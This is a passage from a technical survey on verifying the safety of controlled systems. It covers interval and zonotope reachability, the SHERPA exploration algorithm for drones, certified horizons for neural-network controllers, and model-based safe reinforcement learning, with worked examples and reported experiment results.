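The simplest remedy is to split the boxes. With the awkward formula 3x − x + u, the program can cut the surviving set into pieces 0.1 wide before each step. The set's lower end then moves from 1.4 to 1.7, 2.3, 3.5, 5.9 and 10.7, and the set is empty at step 5, as it was with the better formula.

Splitting also reduces the wrapping effect, but it can require a very large number of boxes. If the program divides the rotating square into 40,000 squares of width 0.01, each one still becomes 16 times as wide in eight steps, but their centres return to the right places, so together they cover a region only 7.5% wider than the original square. A division this fine in six dimensions would require 64 trillion boxes.

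Another remedy for the dependency problem is the mean-value form. It evaluates the function at the centre c of the interval and uses the derivative to limit how much the function can change from there:

f(x) lies in f(c) + f′([x])·([x] − c).

For 3x − x + u, the derivative with respect to x is exactly 2, so this form gives the correct box [1.8, 4.2]. For a nonlinear function such as f(x) = x − x², the form is most useful on small intervals.

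| Interval for x | True width of the range | Width from the plain formula | Width from the mean-value form |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| [0.49, 0.51] | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

Making the interval ten times narrower divides the plain formula's result by ten and the mean-value form's result by a hundred. For several variables, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) use a tighter version of the mean-value form in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*. When they calculate the range of the derivative with respect to one variable, they fix all later variables at their central values instead of letting them vary.

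For linear systems, the program can also calculate several steps at once by multiplying their matrices first and then applying the product to the box. Eight rotations of 45° return every state to where it started, so calculating them this way causes no wrapping. A safety proof must also cover the steps in between, but the program can calculate each of them directly from the starting box.

Revol compares this approach with methods that rotate the coordinate axes so that the sides of the box line up better with the motion. Lohner's method chooses new axes at every step. Its theoretical bound on the width is tighter than those for methods that choose the axes once, but its computing time per step grows with the cube of the number of variables instead of the square.

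#### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope can have slanted sides. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, …, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …,

where each α lies between −1 and 1. To apply a linear map, the program multiplies the centre and the vectors by the matrix. The result is exact, so a zonotope that starts as the rotating square is the same square again after eight steps. An unknown action adds another vector to the list at each step, and programs usually have to shorten the list eventually, which makes the set slightly larger.

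Althoff and Krogh note in *Zonotope Bundles for the Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets* that the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. This is a problem for the upper-bound procedure, which has to enclose the remaining piece in a new and usually larger zonotope whenever it discards failed states. Althoff and Krogh instead store several zonotopes and treat the set as their intersection, without calculating its shape. The lower-bound procedure avoids the problem because it doesn't discard any states.

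Taylor models can also follow curved sets. They describe the state as a polynomial plus a small interval that covers the remaining error. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, x = 0.5 + 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1. Then x − x² becomes 0.25 − 0.01α², which gives the exact range from 0.24 to 0.25. The polynomials become long when there are many variables. With six variables and terms up to the fourth degree, each has 210 coefficients.

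### Boxes from a single trajectory

Mixed-monotone embedding calculates the boxes with little computation. In the simplest case, the function never decreases, so its smallest value on an interval is at the lower end and its largest is at the upper end, and two evaluations give the exact range. For x′ = 2x + u, the lower end of the box follows L′ = 2L − 1 and the upper end follows U′ = 2U + 1. Starting from L = 1.4, the lower end moves to 1.8, 2.6, 4.2, 7.4 and 13.8, which proves again that the system fails by step 5.

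Many functions increase in some places and decrease in others. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, write such a function as a difference g(x) − h(x), where neither g nor h ever decreases. On a box with lower corner L and upper corner U, the function then lies between

g(L) − h(U) and g(U) − h(L).

If the program repeats the calculation with these two values as the new corners, it follows a single trajectory of a system with twice as many variables. Each point on it gives a box that contains all the states the original system could have reached.

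How tight the boxes are depends on the choice of g and h. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval [0, 2]. Choosing g = x and h = 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives the interval [−2, 2], while g = min(x, 1) and h = max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no choice of g and h can give an interval narrower than the function's total rise and fall, which is 2 here. The second choice is therefore optimal, although the function's true range is [0, 1].

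Embedding reduces the computation needed for each box but does not remove the wrapping effect. For the 45° rotation, the box still grows by a factor of √2 at each step. In continuous time, a full turn enlarges it by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

The sides of the enclosing shape can also turn as the system moves, instead of staying parallel to the axes. In *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) turn the sides and adjust their distance from the centre to compensate for any error. A single trajectory of a larger system still gives all the enclosures. Their other 2025 paper treats the turning as a control problem and uses an optimiser to search for the motion that makes the final set as small as possible. Every motion it tries gives a valid enclosure, so the program can stop at any time. For a linear system without disturbances, the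 sides can turn exactly with the states, so the rotating square stays the same size.

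## A quadrotor exploring with uncertain dynamics: the SHERPA algorithm

The interval calculations for x′ = 2x + u assumed that the engineer knows the dynamics and the failure set exactly. Neither is known exactly when a drone learns to fly in an unfamiliar room. Its motors may be weaker than expected, and the walls are unknown until its sensors detect them. *SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015) proposed the Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm for this situation. It lets a learning agent try an action only if the program has found a way back afterwards.

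The agent has an interval model of its own dynamics and a warning signal. In a task from *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016), pitching the drone speeds it up or slows it down by 0.24 to 0.6 m/s², a value the agent does not know exactly. At 1 m/s, the drone therefore needs between 0.83 and 2.08 m to stop. The warning comes on within 2.5 m of any wall but does not show where the wall is. When the warning is off, everything within that range is safe.

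The sensor detects walls, but not whether a crash has become unavoidable. At 1.2 m/s, the highest speed in the task, the drone may need 3 m to stop, so it may already be too late to brake when the warning comes on. The drone can still turn away, because even at its slowest turning rate of 45° per second, it gets only 1.5 m closer to the wall before flying parallel to it.

### One decision, step by step

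*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Nunes, 2019) describes SHERPA using a flowchart from Mannucci's thesis, *Safe Online Robust Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017). The agent's policy proposes an action, and the interval model gives a box that contains every state the action could lead to. If the box lies within the region that the sensors have shown to be safe, the program searches for a backup, a short sequence of further actions that returns the drone close to a state it has already visited. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022) adds that the drone must stay in the safe region all the way back. The program has to check whole boxes rather than a single predicted path because the true value could lie anywhere in the model's intervals.

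If the program finds a backup, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the program tries another action. After a set number of failed attempts, the agent carries out its backup from an earlier decision, and the process starts again.

For example, let x′ = ax + u, where the agent knows only that a lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and let "close" mean within 0.25. The agent is at 0.3 and proposes u = 0.1, which leads to the interval [0.67, 0.73]. From there, u = −1 leads to [0.27, 0.53]. Every state in that interval is within 0.25 of 0.3, so the agent has a backup and can take the proposed action.

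If it proposes u = 0.4 instead, the next state lies in [0.97, 1.03]. Even the strongest correction, u = −1, moves the upper end to 1.16 and then to 1.44, so no backup exists for the whole interval and the program rejects the action. Rejecting it is right if a = 2.1, because the viability kernel then ends at 0.91. If a = 1.9, the kernel extends to 1.11 and the action would have been safe.

### A way back instead of a deadline

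SHERPA never calculates T(x). Suppose the drone flew from a state s to a state x, and a backup would return it exactly to s. If its dynamics are fixed and deterministic, the drone could repeat this round trip forever, so x is viable and T(x) is infinite. A round trip of any length is therefore enough to prove viability, whereas an ordinary look-ahead has to cover T_f steps.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulated an agent exploring the ground around a crater without this requirement to ensure its return. The agent soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. But the requirement excludes some viable states. The braking car can stop safely in front of the wall, but it cannot return to an earlier position because it cannot reverse.

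SHERPA only requires the backup to return close to s, which weakens the proof of safety. In the system x′ = 2x + u, the state 1 is viable, but from 1.001 the system fails within 13 steps. A backup that ends near a visited state therefore proves infinite safety only if every state it might end in is viable. Otherwise, a verified backup of k steps proves only that T(x) > k.

Even this lower bound depends on the interval model. If the drone's true deceleration is 0.2 m/s², below the assumed minimum of 0.24, it needs 2.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, more than the predicted maximum of 2.08 m. It would then hit a wall 2.2 m away even though the program had verified that it could stop in time. De Buysscher and colleagues call the need for such a model a considerable drawback, and their own method estimates the model during flight.

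SHERPA gives no upper bound on T(x). Its search is heuristic and may miss a backup that exists, so a failed search does not prove that the state is doomed. With five possible actions and five steps, there are 3,125 sequences. If 1% of them are valid backups, 40 random attempts miss them all about two times in three. An exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proves that, for a related problem, restricting an agent to the full set of policies guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard. Its algorithm uses only some of these policies, so it is efficient but may explore less well than the best safe policy.

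### Ten thousand flights in a small room

Nunes tested SHERPA on a simulated quadrotor in a room 3 m wide and 2 m high. The drone started at rest in the middle and could move sideways and vertically. Its policy proposed random actions, so only SHERPA kept it away from the walls. The search covered five steps ahead and allowed 10 attempts to find an action and 40 to find a backup.

Over 10,000 runs, the drone lasted 171.5 steps on average with SHERPA and 148.0 without it. Looking ten steps ahead raised the average to 216.0 but took more computing time. In one typical run, the agent took 291 ordinary actions and used a backup nine times.

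These results are weaker than those in Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018). *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* reports that SHERPA avoided the dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor task. Nunes found that the remaining crashes happened mainly because the drone built up more speed than its limited controls could correct. Returning to a visited state offers little protection if the drone was already moving too fast when it first passed through that state.

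### Safety metrics for slower responses

Mannucci and colleagues introduced a second algorithm, OptiSHERPA, for systems whose dynamics are too complex for SHERPA. It uses safety metrics, and its test case is controlling an aircraft's altitude. The pilot or controller moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, to change how fast the nose rises or falls. This changes the angle at which the wings meet the air, which gradually bends the flight path, and the altitude responds only after that. A search over a few steps may therefore find no way back to an earlier altitude, while a longer search produces boxes that are too large to be useful.

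The 2016 paper develops such metrics in a method that replaces the backup search. Before the flight, the program divides the state space into tiles and uses the interval model to find all the tiles that each action could lead to. It rounds outwards, which avoids the error of the coarse grid on which the braking car never moved, but also makes the predicted range widen quickly. A drone flying at 0.3 m/s covers 0.15 m in a step of 0.5 s, which the program counts as either zero or one tile of 0.5 m. After five steps, the prediction ranges from no movement to 2.5 m, although the drone has moved 0.75 m.

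The program therefore considers only commands that repeat one action for three to five steps. It scores the states in which each command could end, carries out the first action of the best command and then repeats the calculation. Mannucci and colleagues tested two ways of scoring:

- The operative metric gives a tile 1 if the agent has visited it, 0 if the sensors have shown it to be safe, −100 if it is unknown and −1,000,000 if it may be fatal. A command's score is the average over all the tiles in which it could end.
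- The proximity metric favours commands that end near visited states and deducts points if the possible end states are widely spread. The designer decides how much each variable counts. In the quadrotor task, position counts five times as much as heading.

A command with a high score may still lead to failure, even if it is the best available, because the program no longer requires a complete safe path back.

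In the quadrotor task, the drone had to fly for 300 steps, or 150 seconds, in a 10 m by 10 m room without hitting a wall or exceeding the speed limit. In the aircraft task, the controller had to keep the altitude within 80 ft of its starting value for 600 steps, or 60 seconds, without stalling. The interval model allowed the elevator to be up to 5% stronger or weaker than normal. With random actions, runs lasted an average of 19.3 steps in the first task and 60 in the second. Nunes repeated both experiments with 100 runs for each metric.

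| Task and metric | Success rate, 2016 | Average steps, 2016 | Success rate, Nunes | Average steps, Nunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, operative | 100% | 300 | 99% | 296 |
| Quadrotor, proximity | 44% | 161 | 7% | 69 |
| Aircraft, operative | 15.7% | 154 | 54% | 444 |
| Aircraft, proximity | 22% | 350 | 90% | 571 |

In both studies, the operative metric was better for the quadrotor and the proximity metric was better for the aircraft. But the success rates differ widely, and Nunes does not explain why.

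The aircraft failed because the controller checked only the next half second. An aircraft flying at 300 ft/s on a 4° descent loses about 21 ft per second, so it descends only about 10 ft during the longest command. With the operative metric, the controller let the aircraft sink as long as the next half second looked safe. About 13.5 seconds into one run, every command looked unsafe. The controller then picked an action at random, and the aircraft soon left the permitted range.

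The proximity metric favored altitudes close to earlier ones, so the aircraft descended more slowly. In the quadrotor task, the same metric sometimes stopped the exploration. If the drone happened to turn at the start, it kept circling for the rest of the run.

Nunes combined the two metrics by using the proximity metric normally and switching to the operative metric after a warning. The combination succeeded in 28% of the quadrotor runs and 88% of the aircraft runs, which was neither the best nor the worst result in either task. It took 0.74 seconds to calculate each 0.1-second step of the aircraft task, so it was too slow for a real flight. The proximity metric alone took less than a thousandth of a second.

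### A fixed backup and a learned model

Nunes also replaced the given intervals with a Gaussian process model of the prediction error, estimated from 50 trial actions at the start of each run. A Gaussian process predicts a value together with its uncertainty. In the aircraft task, the success rate fell from 90% to 85% with the proximity metric and from 54% to 11% with the operative metric.

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics themselves. The designer supplies a backup policy in advance, so the algorithm does not search for a new backup at each step. This policy is a linear controller that steers the system towards a point where it can rest. The designer also supplies a safe controlled invariant set around that point, and the backup policy keeps the system inside this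 set despite disturbances.

Before the agent acts, the program predicts the effect of one action from the learned policy followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. For each step, it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safe region and the last lies within the invariant set, the agent carries out the learned action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes an earlier method that switches between a learned and a backup policy in this way, but for known dynamics.

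The invariant set closes the gap left by SHERPA's "close" return, so N need not reach T_f. If N is too small, the program rejects some actions from which the system could recover, but the proof still holds. As with SHERPA, a rejected action gives no upper bound on T(x).

The guarantee is probabilistic. Goodall allows a small risk at each step and adds the risks over the run. With a risk of 0.01% per step and 1,000 steps, the probability of staying safe is at least 90%. The guarantee assumes that the system starts in the invariant set, the learned model estimates its own errors correctly, and a Gaussian distribution describes the predicted states well enough. An interval model needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its bounds must be correct from the start.

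The stated risk per step also appears too low. Goodall chooses the size of the ellipsoids from the normal distribution for a single variable. For a risk of 0.01%, this gives 3.72 standard deviations, but with four variables the state falls outside an ellipsoid of that size about 0.8% of the time. A state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe. If the safe region is a box, the risk of crossing any of its eight sides at one predicted step is at most 0.08%. This bound is still eight times the stated figure.

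The shielded agents had no safety violations at the end of training in any of the ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate enough. In a task where an agent had to drive up a hill without hitting a wall behind it, the shielded agent's average return was 91.3, compared with 85.1 for Bastani's method, which had access to the exact dynamics. In a navigation task with an obstacle, a penalty-based method had a higher return than the shielded agent (34.2 against 22.9), but its probability of staying safe was zero.

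The most complex task used a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, with N = 100. The robot never fell and collected the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright. But the backup policy took over at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and notes that finding large enough invariant sets for such robots remains an open problem.

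## Neural-network controllers: how many steps can be certified

Goodall's shield depends on a backup policy. Without one, the designer has to prove that the neural network itself keeps the system safe. The usual proof encloses the states step by step, as the lower-bound procedure does for a fixed plan, except that the actions come from the network.

### Pushing a box through a network

The system x′ = 2x + u, which fails when |x| reaches 8, is again a convenient test case. This time a small neural network chooses u:

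u = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1).

When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the network outputs −2x, which takes the system to 0 in one step. It outputs −1 when x is above 0.5 and +1 when x is below −0.5.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a box, meaning an interval for each input, through a network one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. To find its highest output, the program takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. For the lowest output, it does the opposite. A function that never decreases, such as max(0, z), needs evaluating only at the two ends of its input interval.

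For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the first neuron outputs between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between 0 and 0.2. IBP therefore gives

u in 1 − [1.8, 2.2] + [0, 0.2] = [−1.2, −0.6].

Adding this to 2x gives a next state between −0.4 and 0.6, while the true range is 0 to 0.2. The upper end of 0.6 would require x = 0.6 and u = −0.6, but at x = 0.6 the network outputs −1. This is the dependency problem again, because the interval for u no longer shows which x led to which u. A tighter interval for u solves only part of the problem, since even the exact range, from −1 to −0.8, gives a next state between −0.2 and 0.4.

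CROWN, a method from 2018, instead bounds the output by linear functions of the input. It replaces each neuron by an upper and a lower straight line, then works backwards from the output until only the input is left. In the example, the first neuron is always positive, so it equals 2x + 1 exactly. The second switches on at x = 0.5, and its output lies between the parallel lines x − 0.5 and x − 0.4. Together they give

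−x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x − 0.4.

The program can now substitute these bounds into the dynamics before it inserts numbers for x. The next state lies between x − 0.5 and x − 0.4, which puts it between −0.1 and 0.2. On that box, the second neuron is always off and the bounds give u = −2x exactly, so the state after that is 0.

| Method | Range of u | Next state | Steps proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−1.2, −0.6] | [−0.4, 0.6] | 2 |
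| Exact range of u, then intervals | [−1, −0.8] | [−0.2, 0.4] | 4 |
| Linear bounds, substituted into the dynamics | [−1.1, −0.8] | [−0.1, 0.2] | all |

### The certified horizon

Kresse and colleagues define a controller as certified safe to horizon H if the enclosures for the first H control steps do not overlap the failure set. The enclosures must also cover the motion between steps, since a car could otherwise hit something between two checks. The horizon is infinite if the enclosure at some step lies inside the enclosure at the step before, with no overlap with the failure set up to then, because the same calculation then applies to every later step. In the example, this happens at step 2 with the linear bounds, because 0 lies between −0.1 and 0.2.

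A certified horizon of H proves that T(x) > H for every state x in the starting set. It gives no upper bound on T(x), and neither does an actual crash, because another controller might last longer.

A failed certificate does not prove that the controller can fail. With IBP, the enclosure in the example overlaps the failure set at step 3, although the network never fails from any of the starting states. Kresse and colleagues encountered a similar case with a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles. The car had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation at step 3. Either the test runs had missed a rare failure or the enclosure was too large.

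### Repairing a controller that fails the test

Kresse and colleagues use controllers made of small lookup tables, which are easier to enclose than ordinary networks and can still be trained by gradient descent. Each controller divides the state space into cells and takes one constant action in each cell. A program cuts each box along the cell borders, so it knows the exact action for every piece and only has to enclose the motion. To limit the number of boxes, it then merges those that land in the same cell. If a merged box fails, the program repeats the step without merging, in case the merging caused the failure.

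If the failure remains, the repair program ReachECO looks for a different action in the failing box. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action after which every possible next box still has a safe action. It keeps going back until it finds a safe continuation past the original failure or reaches the start. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs. The program stores the corrections in an extra table and leaves the controller unchanged everywhere else.

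T_f limits how far back this search has to go, although Kresse and colleagues do not make the connection. A controller that starts in the viability kernel and fails must have left the kernel at some step, and failure follows at most T_f steps later. The last state in which a different action could have prevented the failure is therefore at most T_f + 1 steps before it. Loose enclosures may force the program to go back further.

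The car-following experiment fits this pattern. The controller has to avoid hitting a car ahead moving at constant speed, and it can change the relative speed at up to 100 m/s², far more than real brakes can. With a gap of 30 m, it can avoid a collision at closing speeds of up to 77 m/s, in 8 steps of 0.1 s. With a gap of 100 m, the limits are 141 m/s and 15 steps. For gaps of up to 30 m, the program ran many searches three to seven steps deep. For gaps of up to 100 m, it needed depths of 11 or more. With 11 possible actions at each step, there are about 285 billion sequences of 11 steps, so the full search was no longer feasible.

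Information about the doomed states shortens the search. The repair times for gaps of up to 30 m, including the proof, were as follows.

| What the program used | Average time |
|---|---|
| The failure set only | 163 s |
| Doomed boxes found during the search | 29 s |
| Doomed boxes computed beforehand | 11 s |
| Doomed boxes found during the search, with full braking as the only repair | 5 s |
| The exact edge of the viability kernel | 3 s |

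With the exact edge, every search was only one step deep.

Before the repair, the five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. Afterwards, all five had an infinite certified horizon from about 96% of the safe states in the tested range. For gaps of up to 100 m, given the exact edge, the repair took 2 s and changed the action in 8% of states. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures until it passed took 25 s and changed the action in 97% of states.

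The program's list of doomed boxes also gives upper bounds on T(x), but only for the actions it has tried. In the car-following task, trying only full braking is enough, because no other action delays the crash longer. In a task where steering could help, the program might list viable states as doomed if it tried only full braking.

The other two tasks have four state variables each. In one, a spacecraft must dock while obeying a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The proof covers more than 850 steps of 1 s, by which time every trajectory has reached the dock. It does not cover what happens after docking, because trajectories that dock count as finished. The three controllers took between 15 and 65 minutes each to certify. One needed no repair, one needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. In a 2025 verification competition,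 no entry certified the whole of a smaller starting region, even for 40 steps. The controller for the car with the two obstacles needed changes in 39 cells, which took 42 s. Test runs almost never visited some of these cells.

### More variables and longer horizons

Most neural controllers aren't constant on cells, so proofs about them need bounds on the network's output. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes DiffReach, a program that carries linear bounds through both the network and the dynamics. DiffReach represents the state with a Taylor model that is linear in the initial uncertainty, so the model's size grows only quadratically with the number of variables.

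At each control step, CROWN gives the action as a linear function of the same uncertainty. The program then holds the action constant and calculates the motion until the next control step. Shen and Chou require CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, as in the example above, so that the result is again a linear function plus an interval. Similar earlier programs usually converted the state to a box before applying CROWN, which lost the connection between x and u.

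Shen and Chou tested the enclosures on a simulated system of six quadrotors connected by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 steps of 0.02 s, the enclosures' position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulated trajectories. The true excess is probably smaller, because the simulations may have missed some extreme states. The calculation took 0.20 s on a graphics processor, compared with 0.14 s for a single quadrotor with 12 variables.

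A robot arm with ten joints and 40 variables was harder. After 100 steps of 0.01 s, the enclosure for the horizontal position of the arm's tip was 0.84 wide, while the simulated positions spanned 0.48. Splitting the starting box into 512 pieces reduced the width to 0.74 and raised the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 s.

Longer horizons degraded the enclosures more than extra variables did. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the enclosure's median volume was 1.9 times the simulated volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These figures exclude the 42% of trajectories whose enclosures became infinite. Splitting the box into eight parts along the quadrotor's three rotation angles lowered the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%. The certified horizon may therefore end long before the system is in any danger.

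A designer can also train the network to be easier to enclose. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large enclosures to the training objective. This made the enclosures much smaller and the predictions and tracking only slightly worse. Their planner uses these enclosures to choose actions, and it updated its plan about ten times per second on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped object. If the dynamics are also learned, the guarantee applies to the learned model. A certified horizon of 100 steps then gives a lower bound on the model's T(x), but it gives a lower bound on the real system's T(x) only if the model's errors are also bounded.

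Fingerhut and colleagues design their networks to be mixed-monotone, so evaluations at two opposite corners of a box are enough to bound the output. IBP gives the same bounds for these networks but took about ten times as long in their tests. They compared the width of the bounds with the range of sampled outputs for a network with one input.

| Layers | Mixed-monotone bounds | CROWN | CROWN with optimised lines |
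|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

At eight layers, CROWN took 256 times as long as the mixed-monotone bounds, and its optimised version took 20,600 times as long. The mixed-monotone bounds therefore suit deep networks, but they suit shallow ones only if training also penalises the width of the bounds. For a three-layer network that modelled two connected water tanks, a small penalty reduced that width from 1.88 times the sampled range to the same width as the range, with almost no loss of accuracy.

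Fingerhut and colleagues also applied a tank network repeatedly, and the enclosure stayed close to the sampled states. But the tanks are an unusually easy case. With a constant inflow, higher starting levels always lead to higher levels later, so the highest and lowest starting levels determine the exact box at every step. A controller that has to counteract the system's motion is harder to certify. For x′ = 2x + u, even the exact range of the network's output was enough to prove only four steps safe.

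### A network that imitates a safety filter

Some controllers can be proved safe without enclosing their trajectories. A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. A filter changes the ordinary controller's action as little as possible while limiting how fast h may fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the edge. If an action that meets this limit always exists, the system can never leave the set, so every state in it is viable.

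The filter may still cause unwanted behaviour. For example, it can leave a robot stuck behind an obstacle forever. Enclosing the filter's trajectories would reveal this, but that is difficult because the filter solves an optimisation problem at every moment. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, therefore train a network to imitate the filter. They enclose the network's trajectories with CROWN and a mixed-monotone embedding, then widen each box to allow for the difference between the network and the filter.

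Let M be the network's largest error, ℓ the largest effect of a unit of control on the state's rate of change, and c a limit on the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. If c is constant, the boxes need to be wider on each side by

r(t) = ℓM·(e^(ct) − 1)/c.

With ℓ = 1 and M = 0.19, the extra width never exceeds 0.19 if c = −1, because the trajectories converge. If c = 1, it reaches about 4,200 after 10 s, which makes the enclosure useless.

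The published proof takes c from the slope of CROWN's linear bounds instead of from the network itself, which can make r(t) too small. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + N(x), where N(x) = 2·max(0, x) is the network. On a box that is symmetric around zero, CROWN's parallel lines have slope 1, which cancels the −x and gives c = 0, so r(t) = Mt. But for positive x, the system grows at the rate x. A constant error of M in the action then leads to a difference of M(e^t − 1), which after 3 s is about 19M instead of the predicted 3M. Calculating c from the steepest slope of the whole closed-loop system, here 1, corrects the bound.

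The value of M is also uncertain. In the first of two tests, Ajeyemi and colleagues used 0.19, the largest error reported from training on about 100,000 grid points. The error could be larger between those points.

In that test, a point had to move around a circular obstacle to reach a target. The program took about 2.2 s in total to enclose 10 s of motion from each of 12 starting boxes. The results showed which boxes led to the target and which led to a standstill behind the obstacle. The second test had nine starting boxes and took 2.7 s. Both systems had only two state variables. The filter's safety proof does not extend to the network that imitates it, because a small error at the edge of the safe set can carry the point into the obstacle.

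### Locating the edge of the kernel

A certified horizon gives information about T_f only if the starting states are unviable, but the controllers in these experiments started from states that the designers hoped were viable. Relating certified horizons to T_f requires finding the boundary of the viability kernel.

The method of Ye and colleagues sorts boxes into viable, doomed and undecided ones for systems whose dynamics include a neural network, without assuming any particular controller. Its test for viable boxes is stricter than necessary, because a single action must keep every state in the box inside the remaining boxes, and the test checks this with an enclosure that overestimates the set of next states. Splitting the boxes makes the test less strict, because if a state has an action that leads into the interior of the remaining region, every small enough box around that state passes.

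To find a suitable action, the program first bounds the next state by linear functions of u. It uses CROWN-type bounds for the network and a linear approximation with bounded error for the rest of the dynamics, and takes the worst case over all x in the box. For example, in the system x′ = 2x + u, the next states from the box between 0.5 and 0.75 lie between 1 + u and 1.5 + u. They fit between −1 and 1 only if u is −0.5 or less, so the program can check the entire range of actions by trying one on each side of −0.5. The bounds get looser as the range of actions grows, so the program can also divide that range into slices.

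To save time, the program tests neither dividing points such as −0.5 nor the two ends of the action range. For the box from 0.75 to 1, only u = −1 works, so the program rejects this box although all its states are viable. The resulting set is slightly too small, which is an error on the safe side.

For the doomed boxes, the program encloses the next states under all actions in each slice, so its upper bounds on T(x), unlike ReachECO's, hold for every possible action. Because some boxes are undecided, the largest of these bounds is not a bound on T_f, as was also the case with the cells of Tabbara and colleagues.

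However, a horizon certified from a doomed box can give a lower bound on T_f. With boxes of width 2^(−10), the lowest doomed box in the system x′ = 2x + u runs from about 1.001 to 1.002, and every state in it fails within 13 steps. The small network from the start of this section outputs −1 there, the best possible action. Linear bounds certify the network for 11 steps from this box, so T_f is at least 12. IBP certifies only five steps, which proves only that T_f is at least 6.

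## Simulated walking and running robots: choosing a look-ahead without a computed bound

The simulated robots on which researchers usually test safe reinforcement learning have too many state variables for a grid, so designers pick the look-ahead by hand. Thomas and colleagues picked ten steps. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), uses this number both as the length of its predicted trajectories and in place of the unknown H* in the rule for the penalty C.

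### Learning from predicted falls

The engineer specifies which states count as failures, but not which states are doomed. SMBPO learns a model of the robot's dynamics from recorded motion and uses it to predict falls. The model consists of several neural networks trained on the same data. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward, together with their uncertainty. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.

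The robot runs an episode with its current policy, and the program then retrains the networks. The program follows the policy for ten steps in the learned model, starting from recorded states and using a randomly chosen network to predict each step. These predicted steps supply 90% of the data for training the policy, and real steps supply the rest. A failed state has the value −C/(1 − γ), which is the discounted sum of a reward of −C at every step forever.

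A fall 30 steps away can still lower a state's value, although no predicted trajectory is that long. Each update uses the value of the next state, so information about a fall can pass backwards from one trajectory to another. A bigger concern is that the penalty C may be too small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the rule gives C = 0.11 for ten steps and 0.65 for 50. If the longest unavoidable fall takes 50 steps, an agent with perfect values may therefore still prefer to fall under the ten-step penalty.

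### The worst case in the proof, the average in the program

The safety theorem assumes a model that returns a set of possible next states, and this set must always contain the true one. The proof then values each action by the worst state in the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in the set of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Thomas and colleagues call this update the Bellmin operator. Repeating it converges to a single set of pessimistic values, each no higher than the true value. The penalty rule keeps the true value of every unsafe action below r_min/(1 − γ), the value of collecting the lowest reward forever. So if some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe.

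Taking the minimum assumes the worst-case model error, as Liniger and Lygeros do for the rounding error of their grid. In the system x′ = 2x + u, if the error can shift the next state by up to 0.1, the region |x| ≤ 0.9 is still safe, but if it can shift the state by more than 0.5, no safe region remains. The theorem is therefore useful only where the model is accurate, which is mostly near recorded states.

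SMBPO departs from the theorem in two ways. The proof needs a set of predictions that includes the true next state, but the networks make only a handful of predictions, which will almost never include the exact next state of a robot that moves continuously. SMBPO also averages over the networks instead of taking the minimum, because Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better. They suspect that the minimum was too cautious and hindered exploration.

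Using the average instead of the minimum can change which action is chosen. Suppose three networks lead to values of 60, 50 and −20 for one action, and 25 each for another. The first action has the higher average, 30 against 25, but the lower minimum, −20 against 25. If the third network correctly predicts that the first action leads to a fall, a robot that chooses by the average will fall. The case for SMBPO therefore depends on its experiments.

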